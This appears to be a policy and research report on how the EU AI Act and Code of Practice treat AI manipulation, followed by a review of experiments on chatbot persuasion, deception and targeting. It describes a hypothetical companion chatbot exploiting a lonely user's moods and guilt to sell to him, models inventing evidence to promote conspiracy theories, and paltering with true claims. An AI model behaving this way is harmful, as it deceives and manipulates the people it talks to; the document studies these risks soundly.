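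A specific economic situation can be temporary, so this ban may protect people who are unemployed or heavily in debt. Loneliness doesn't qualify someone for this protection, because anyone can be lonely. The Commission says that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a), which requires an authority to prove more.

### A companion that sells

Suppose Daniel, a recently divorced 45-year-old, talks every evening to Mira, a companion chatbot that its company has trained to increase revenue. Over nine weeks, the system learns that Daniel spends most after bad days at work. On those evenings, Mira's messages become more affectionate and mention a premium voice, a virtual holiday or a paid course on recovering from divorce. When he hesitates, Mira writes that it will feel forgotten, and he ends up spending €2,700.

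The technique is probably the easiest part to establish. The system exploits Daniel's loneliness, and the Commission would not require anyone at the company to have planned this. Daniel knows that Mira is an AI and that the company sells things, but that doesn't exempt the case from the ban. Under the broad definition, the technique is also subliminal, because he doesn't know that the offers follow his moods.

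It is much harder to show that he would not have bought these things anyway. Nobody can check what he would have bought in those nine weeks if Mira had been less pushy. People often spend money after a divorce, and Daniel enjoys the conversations. No single message made the difference, and most of the sixty or so chats look merely kind.

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the company switched off the mood-based offers for a random half of its users. If users with the offers spent €90 on average and the others spent €30, the offers would have caused about €60 of extra spending per user. The experiment wouldn't show which of Daniel's purchases the offers caused. More importantly, it wouldn't show that the offers impaired anyone's ability to decide. A supermarket sells more chocolate by putting it next to the till, but nobody thinks this impairs its customers' ability to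 make an informed choice.

The Commission's relaxed standard helps with the first problem, since an authority could rely on the likely effect on an average user. It doesn't help much with the second, which remains a matter of judgement. The company also has the chat logs and any experimental results. Anyone can complain to a national authority, but Daniel would first have to suspect something was wrong.

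Whether a harm is significant can depend on the victim's income. A loss of €2,700 could be serious for someone who earns €1,600 a month and trivial for a surgeon. The number of victims matters, but the European Commission says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. If Mira extracted an extra €30 from each of 100,000 users, the company would gain €3 million, and perhaps nobody would have suffered significant harm. Emotional dependence might count as psychological harm. The Commission's example is a companion app that makes users dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, which is far more extreme than anything that has happened to Daniel. The Commission regards a companion that is merely human-like and engaging as lawful.

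Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't help him unless he were, say, deep in debt and the system exploited that. Mira seems to be the kind of system the ban is meant to stop, but an authority could easily lose the case.

### The first review of the bans

The European Commission must review the list of banned practices every year. It published its first assessment, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in May 2026. Enforcement hadn't begun, so there was little experience to review. Most member states saw no need for changes, and only slightly more than 10% of the 547 respondents to a consultation proposed new bans.

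On manipulation, the Commission mostly answered that Article 5 may already cover the worst cases. It took this view of companion apps, self-help chatbots and dark patterns (interface designs that trick or pressure users), and promised to keep monitoring all of them. For scams, it wants to see how member states interpret "significant financial harm", so that question, which could decide Daniel's case, is still open.

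The European Commission also examined 3,791 incidents collected in an OECD database from January 2024 to May 2025. A significant number involved political disinformation, and the Commission thought the bans might cover some of the systems responsible. But it rejected a proposal to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, because they didn't appear to meet the threshold for prohibition.

The clearest gap it found concerned sexual deepfakes of real people. These images can cause severe harm, but Article 5(1)(a) and (b) don't cover the systems that make them, because those systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

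### What falls between the ban and the Code

| | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | The Code's manipulation entry |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | AI systems | Models with systemic risk |
| Legal approach | Ban | Risk assessment and management |
| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | No threshold in the entry |
| What the influence distorts | Behaviour | Behaviour or beliefs |
| Who is affected | Individuals or groups | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

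The same company may have to deal with both. OpenAI, for example, provides ChatGPT and the models inside it. The European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation before release.

Some influence escapes both the ban and the Code. If a chatbot convinced a few hundred villagers that a local family were spies, and nobody acted on it, neither would apply, because the ban requires distorted behaviour and the Code requires a large population. This gap may be tolerable, because a law that policed what a few hundred people believe would threaten free speech. It is more troubling that a campaign could swing three thousand votes in a marginal constituency without clearly meeting either description. Mira's €30 from each user could also escape both, because the loss per person is too small for the ban and the Code's entry may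 not apply if nobody set out to target a population.

### Platforms, elections and consumers

The Digital Services Act covers some of the election cases. Under Article 34, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks from their services every year, including risks to elections and civic discourse. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) explains that they must consider intentional manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, for example by changing their recommender systems or marking synthetic media. These duties would help if the campaign in the marginal constituency ran on Facebook, but not if it ran inside a chatbot app with fifty thousand users.

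Consumer law fits Mira better because it has no threshold of significant harm. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Neither the Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it yet. Article 10 would ban all traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU. The proposal would also widen the definition of vulnerable consumers to include people whose judgement a serious misfortune has impaired, which might describe Daniel after his divorce. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that the proposal has rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf.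 *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect consumers well in that area. The new rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. They would cover only dealings between traders and consumers, so they would not protect voters from a political campaign.

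## How AI models persuade in conversation

Much of the dispute over the Code's definition depends on how much models can change people's opinions. Researchers have tested this by having tens of thousands of people discuss politics with chatbots. In the largest set of experiments, a conversation of about nine minutes moved people's agreement with a political statement by an average of nine points out of 100. In later experiments, models moved opinions further than expert human persuaders did. The models seem to persuade mostly by supplying a lot of information, which makes it hard to say whether this is manipulation.

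### How researchers measure persuasion

People's ratings of how persuasive they find a message rarely match how much it changes minds, according to Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed the persuasion risk of its o1 model.

Most researchers now measure attitudes before and after a conversation. For example, each participant might rate their agreement with the statement "The government should build more nuclear power stations" from 0 to 100, often by answering three similar questions that the researchers average. A computer then randomly assigns some participants to a persuasive chatbot and the others to a control group, who might chat about something harmless. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If both groups average 45 at the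 start, and the chatbot group averages 58 at the end while the control group averages 48, the effect is 10 percentage points.

Some people give a different answer the second time only because they have thought about the question for longer, so without the control group the researchers would have credited the chatbot with 13 points. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with.

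An effect of 10 points is an average. Every participant might have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them might have moved by 50 and the rest not at all, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Some studies instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy, and those figures aren't comparable with points on the scale.

The better studies also question the same people again weeks or months later to see how much of the change lasts. This helps address the concern that participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear, since they would be unlikely to keep that up for months.

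### What a conversation makes possible

Suppose a chatbot has to persuade Ruth, a hospital porter, that her city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Someone writing a leaflet would have to guess her objections, but the chatbot can ask. Ruth says she starts work at 10 p.m., when hardly any buses run. The chatbot answers that the charge would apply only between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. She accepts this but expects the council to waste the money, so the chatbot tells her how three other cities spent the money from their charges. When she says she doesn't trust councils' figures, it can cite an independent audit or switch to air quality near the hospital.

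With each reply, Ruth tells the chatbot which of her reasons she still holds, so it can avoid arguing for things she already believes. A good canvasser does the same, but the chatbot can draw on far more facts and doesn't need time to type.

Researchers have tried to build these skills into the instructions they give models. Chen and Kalla's team told a model to listen actively, show compassion, build rapport, anticipate counterarguments and adapt its approach to what the person said. The team drew on training materials from earlier experiments with human canvassers.

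The best evidence that conversation makes AI models more persuasive comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message, while others talked to the model that had written it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the conversation moved people 2.9 points further than the message did, making it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. These figures imply an effect of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation.

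That comparison doesn't isolate the chatbot's ability to adapt. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, and people who talked to the model probably also read more arguments. A fairer test would compare the conversation with an essay of the same length that made as many claims. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger experiment is good evidence that a conversation is more persuasive than a short message, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from answering Ruth's own reasons.

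### Model size, training and instructions

The same 2025 project studied what makes a model persuasive. Its three experiments collected nearly 77,000 responses from UK adults, who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to some of the most advanced as of May 2025.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. The trend was clear among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but it disappeared among models that companies had prepared themselves. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which outsiders believe to be much larger, moved them by 10.5.

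An August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached only 8.6 points. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference presumably came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a vast body of text. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computation.

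The researchers then tried post-training models for persuasion themselves. Teaching models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations made no significant difference. They had more success training a separate model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

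This method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the openly available models. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Persuasion may therefore not be "specific" to the most capable models, as the AI Act uses the word. The method added only about 0.6 points for the companies' own models, possibly because those models' drafts were too alike for the choice between them to matter.

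The chatbots' persuasiveness also depended on their instructions, which the researchers assigned at random from eight sets. Telling a chatbot only to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling it to present lots of facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, or 27% more. Other sets told it to use stories, appeals to the person's moral values or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out someone's views at length before arguing. Deep canvassing and moral appeals were less persuasive than the basic instruction to persuade.

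Hackenburg and colleagues explain this result by "information density", the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 0.3 points. They estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between the conditions they tested, and for 75% among the companies' models.

Another large study supports this explanation only in part. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same information instructions and compared the effect with that of a plain request to persuade. Across all four models, the information instructions made no clear difference. They slightly helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but with GPT-4.1 the share of people persuaded fell from 17% to 13%. Asking for more information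 is therefore not a dependable way to make a model more persuasive, perhaps because some models already use plenty of facts without being asked, or use them badly when told to.

### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and Tappin's team also used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. To validate the method, two professional fact-checkers rated a sample, and their ratings agreed closely with the model's. The model rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not.

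Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the information instructions, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

The researchers also looked at the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions used. These conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The conversations contained an average of 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

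The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims, and telling one model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suggests that chatbots make false claims because they have to produce so many claims. If you need a huge number of facts, he says, "you eventually are going to run out of good ones".

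### Voters in three countries

People may hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could change those views too. They recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the voter's views. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

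*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements that researchers had tested in the previous two elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. An experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit effect.

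A six-minute chat had less effect in the US, probably because Americans had heard about Trump for years. It also rarely changed how people planned to vote, even if they felt a little warmer towards the other candidate. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

Facts mattered in this study too. Of the 27 rhetorical strategies the researchers examined, supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. The chatbots used emotional appeals less often, and with less effect. In a more direct test, the researchers barred the model from using facts, and it became far less persuasive.

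The researchers told every chatbot to be factual, and most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more claims that were inaccurate. The difference could come from the models' training text, since right-leaning social media users also share more inaccurate information, according to Waldron. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods through a chatbot without instructing it to.

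### Contests with human persuaders

An effect of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a person could achieve in the same conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some earlier studies in which models matched or beat humans and others in which they fell short, and attributes much of the variation to context. Many of these studies also gave the human persuaders little reason to try hard.

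*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers, and the participant's partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right one or the wrong one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for successful persuasion.

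When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human partner did. Someone who ignored their partner would have agreed with them about half the time, so Claude raised agreement by about 17 percentage points and the humans by about 10. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for a right or a wrong answer, but its influence weakened over the course of the quiz, while the humans' influence did not.

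The human partners in the quiz had no special skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with more skilled human persuaders. In the experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Most of the conversations were about one of ten UK policy proposals, and the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

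| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
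| AI models | – | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best could win £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them, showing them how far each of their conversations had moved people, and letting them read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

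Speed was a large part of the AI's advantage. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. When the researchers made the AI wait as long as a debater and write messages of similar length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered their ratings of how well they felt understood by only 7. Liu and colleagues had suggested that models persuade by expressing more conviction than people do, but differences in confident language didn't explain the AI's lead over the debaters.

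The format clearly favours a machine. A debater speaking aloud can say far more than 54 words in 95 seconds, and the participants had no reason to trust a stranger over text. The researchers acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold in speech or against persuaders whom people already know. A doctor texting a patient might be more persuasive than any of the debaters.

The last experiment raises fewer doubts, because professional fundraisers do ask strangers for money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for the charity. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. People may be more careful with larger sums, but the result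 shows that the AI's advantage is not limited to survey opinions.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

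### Whether people would listen outside a study

All these researchers paid people to take part. In ordinary life, someone who doesn't want to discuss road charging with a chatbot can close the chat. Chen and colleagues describe persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must receive a message and then accept it. Because survey experiments ensure that the first step happens, they can overstate how persuasive a chatbot would be in a real campaign. Outside the study, Ruth would also hear from opponents of the charge.

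One partial reply is that participants in the 2025 UK experiments continued for seven turns on average, although they could have left after two and kept their payment. But people who sign up for studies may enjoy such conversations more than most.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides better evidence, because its participants were registered voters who had used the researchers' chatbot for everyday tasks over several months. A single openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income shifted support for the policy by 21 percentage points. A chatbot that covertly argued its case over eight weeks, whenever a natural opening arose, had only about a tenth of the effect on attitudes, partly because such openings were rare.

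Rarity explains only part of the gap. The researchers estimate that people who did receive the covert arguments changed their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation, and people who received more of them were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be much weaker than a sustained discussion. The field evidence therefore suggests that survey experiments overstate both how often people receive a chatbot's arguments and how readily they accept them in everyday use. The experiments still reasonably measure what a model can do in a sustained conversation about the issue, which is relevant to the Code because its entry covers enhanced capabilities. But a provider also has to estimate how probable the harm is, and for that it would need to know how often people have such conversations.

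### When the main lever is information

If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying facts, the strongest persuasion measured so far looks a lot like rational persuasion, in which people change their minds because of reasons and evidence. Several techniques that sound more manipulative, such as emotional appeals, worked less well. A provider could therefore report that its model moves opinions by 13 points and still deny that the model distorts anything.

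The clearest exception is when the facts are wrong. If Ruth accepts the road charge because of an audit that doesn't exist, she has reasoned from false evidence and probably won't notice. In the contest with the experts, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

Rand points out that accurate facts can also mislead when others are left out. A chatbot could tell Ruth about cleaner air and faster buses but not about the effect on low-paid drivers. Debaters and almost every campaign leaflet do the same. If one-sided evidence counted as distortion, the Code's entry would cover most political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest comparing AI persuasion with whatever it replaces, since much existing advocacy is selective or misleading. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human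 persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

People may also be unable to examine the evidence as fast as it arrives. Thirty-seven claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes is roughly one every 23 seconds, including the time the person spends typing. Ruth wouldn't have time to check them all, though she could check any one of them.

More claims persuade more people, but the researchers say their data can't distinguish between three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In either case, people are responding to what the claims say. But they might instead take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. That would be much closer to bypassing their reasoning, even if every claim were true.

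Psychologists have found that changes of opinion tend to fade faster when people make them without much thought. At the follow-up several months later, the AI's effect was about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was about 5%. This is weak evidence against the idea that the AI merely overwhelmed people, since both remaining effects are small and the human one may be zero. A better test would give some people many weak claims and others a few strong ones.

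A persuasion score alone therefore can't show that a model meets the Code's description. Two chatbots that each moved Ruth's neighbours by 13 points would get the same score in the experiments, even if one gave an accurate account of the road charge and the other invented a third of its facts.

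## What deception adds to persuasion

Researchers told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories. When the models were free to invent evidence, they could strengthen people's belief in the theories about as much as they could weaken it. Telling the models to use only true claims removed most of their power to mislead, but not all of it, because true claims can mislead too.

### Lies, half-truths, hidden aims and false identities

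Suppose Omar asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into a particular investment fund. The simplest way for the chatbot to deceive him is to lie, for example by saying the fund has never had a losing year. Anyone with the fund's accounts could expose the lie.

The chatbot could instead tell him that the fund went up in eight of the last ten years, which may be true. But if it gained 5% in each good year and lost 25% in each bad one, Omar would have lost about 17% of his money over the decade. Psychologists call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A fact-checker who checked each of the chatbot's claims would pass them all. To expose the deception, someone would have to work out what Omar now believes and what the chatbot left out.

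The chatbot might also hide its aim by presenting itself as an independent adviser when the fund's owner is paying for it. Checking what it says about the fund wouldn't reveal this. An investigator would need to see the chatbot's instructions or the company's contracts, or at least compare its advice with that of other chatbots.

Finally, the chatbot might pose as a retired bank manager. A fact-check could expose this in principle, but fact-checkers usually examine claims about the subject, not about the speaker. If Omar assumes he is talking to a person, there may be no statement to check. A false identity may make little difference to how well the arguments work. In an experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that an AI could still talk people out of conspiracy theories when they took it for a human.

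### Comparing honest and deceptive models

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict on the headline, and some also saw a reason for the verdict. All participants could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

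A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.7. Adding a deceptive reason increased these effects by 0.3 and 0.7 points. Deceptive reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest reasons did. They were less effective when they didn't logically support the verdict. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected.

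The reasons came from GPT-3, a very old model, and the researchers selected the best ones. The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare, because someone who correctly gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. If participants were mostly right to begin with, the deceptive reasons could shift their ratings further.

The same problem affects the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude argued for right or wrong answers. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of the truth, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% of the answers right. Honest arguments raised that score by 12 percentage points, to 82%, and deceptive ones lowered it by slightly more, to 55%.

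These figures could also support the opposite conclusion. Honest arguments corrected roughly two-fifths of the answers that people would otherwise have got wrong, while deceptive arguments led people to get wrong only about a fifth of the answers they would otherwise have got right. A better test of whether the truth has an advantage would start with people who could move equally far in either direction.

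### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, about 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then spent about eight minutes talking to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence, while a control group talked to it about something else. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect had not detectably faded after two months.

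In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in this study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The main results hold in the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted that September. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

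The newer work tests whether the same method can spread conspiracy theories. True claims might be more persuasive than false ones, because they tend to have more and better evidence behind them and people may be less gullible than many suppose. But a liar can invent exactly the evidence that someone would find convincing, and few people can check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. The rating had to be between 25 and 75 out of 100, so that belief could rise or fall. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued either for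 or against the theory.

| Model | Instruction about evidence | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | May invent it | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | May invent it | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Must be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent it | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
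| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent it | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | May invent it | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, its effects in moving people towards the theories and away from them were too similar to tell apart. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok moved people slightly further towards the theories than away from them, while Gemini moved them further away. On average, then, capable models that were allowed to lie were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. In the first experiment, people rated the deceptive chatbot's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be because it told them more things they hadn't heard before and supported something they already half believed.

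Arguing for the truth was more effective in two other respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against the theories cut the share who would post in support of them by 24 percentage points. Arguing for them raised that share by at most 9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which could limit how far a false belief spreads beyond the person the chatbot talks to.

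The last experiment also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Corrections and feedback

The researchers had to correct the false beliefs straight away for ethical reasons. Participants first read that the AI might have lied to them. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and went through the false claims in it. One participant who was 49% confident that the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour reached 99% after the deceptive conversation, then dropped to 10% after the correction.

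The correction in the first experiment lowered belief by 19 points on average, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than when they started. Corrections also reversed the effect in the other experiments. This is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a source with access to every claim the first chatbot had made, and people had just learned that they had probably been tricked. There was no later follow-up, so although people talked out of a theory can stay that way for two months, we don't know how long they would go on believing one that a chatbot had talked them into.

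*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience that a chatbot is unreliable. Participants discussed five difficult questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot, which always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong one in others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to rely on the honest chatbot (67% of the time) much more than on the deceptive one (21%). When participants didn't see the correct answers, the deceptive chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the honest one was no more persuasive.

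In these experiments, the truth had an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their answer, which may help explain why that advantage looks stronger in some studies than in others. Students who tried the questions beforehand got only 47% right, about the same as guessing, so most had little knowledge to set against a false argument. Voters may often be in the same position on political questions, and they are rarely told the correct answer afterwards, so someone who believes an invented figure about immigration may never find out that it was wrong.

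### Misleading people with true claims

With the accuracy instruction in the third experiment, GPT-4o was more persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories than for them, which was not the case without the instruction. It remained about as good at arguing against them, while its effect when arguing for them fell by roughly two-thirds. This comparison across experiments is a little less secure than those within each experiment because the researchers recruited the groups separately.

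There were two reasons for the fall. In 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief dropped by 14 points on average in these conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o promoted the theory as instructed, but its effect was only 64% as large as before, or between 7 and 8 points. Costello and colleagues emphasise the first reason more, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the second accounts for slightly more than half of the fall.

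An effect of 7 or 8 points is still substantial for a model that is mostly telling the truth. It seems to have misled people without lying, by picking suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Even in the experiments that allowed lying, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points, close to the overall average. That makes it hard to explain why the accuracy instruction made so much difference. Perhaps one invented document matters more than the average accuracy of a conversation, or perhaps the instruction made GPT-4o more cautious in other ways.

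A propagandist who writes the chatbot's instructions has no reason to include one like this, so the protection would have to come from the provider. In that experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even when its instructions allowed it to lie, which shows that a provider can build such a model. The other three models mostly complied, despite having their usual safeguards. Newer versions may behave differently.

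### What deception benchmarks measure

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many researchers test models for deception with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The main difficulty is telling a lie from a mistake. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes how a benchmark called MASK does this. Testers ask the model a question designed to reveal what it believes, and separately pressure it to say something else. If Omar's chatbot says in a neutral setting that the fund lost money, but when told to boost sales says that the fund made money, it has lied. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, it is probably mistaken.

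*Machine Bullshit* (2025) quantifies a similar comparison. For each statement, the researchers record the probability that the model internally assigns to its being true and whether the model claims that it is true. They then calculate the correlation between the two. A value near +1 means that the model's claims match its internal probabilities, a value near −1 means that the claims systematically contradict them, and a value near zero suggests that the two are largely unrelated.

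Other benchmarks vary the circumstances in which they test models. *DecepEval* (2026) gives models 1,532 tasks in professional settings, each in a neutral version and one that offers a reason or an opportunity to deceive. All nine advanced models tested deceived more often in the second version, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral one. *JANUS* (2026) looks for paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs would tend to miss this, since the model may believe everything it says.

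These tests mostly examine the model, while the Code of Practice defines deception by its effect on others. A model can lie in a benchmark without anyone believing it. In the conspiracy experiments, Gemini made false claims about twice as often as Claude when told to promote a theory, but Claude increased people's confidence in the theories more, and nearly all of the theories were false. A benchmark that counted lies would have ranked Gemini as the more deceptive model.

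*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses customer-service tasks to try to measure some aspects of deception separately. A model's tendency to lie when it had an incentive was distinct from its ability to lie when told to. The customer's initial trust had little effect on how often models lied, but it strongly affected whether the customer detected the lie and whether the lie worked. Further training could also affect the frequency and success of lies differently. A provider that trained its model to lie less often therefore couldn't assume that the remaining lies would be less convincing.

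## What personalised targeting adds

In most experiments, giving AI models a person's age, politics or personality has made them little or no more persuasive. Arguments tailored to each reader sometimes seem to do worse than one good argument written for everybody. But these experiments measure average effects, and personal data may do more damage when someone uses it to find the few people on whom manipulation works.

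### Collecting, choosing and tailoring

In personalised targeting, someone collects or infers data about a person, uses it to choose whom to address, and uses it to decide what to say. These steps don't always occur together. For example, a council might select only the people whose bus route is closing and send them all the same letter, while a shop's chatbot might talk to every visitor but tailor what it says to each one.

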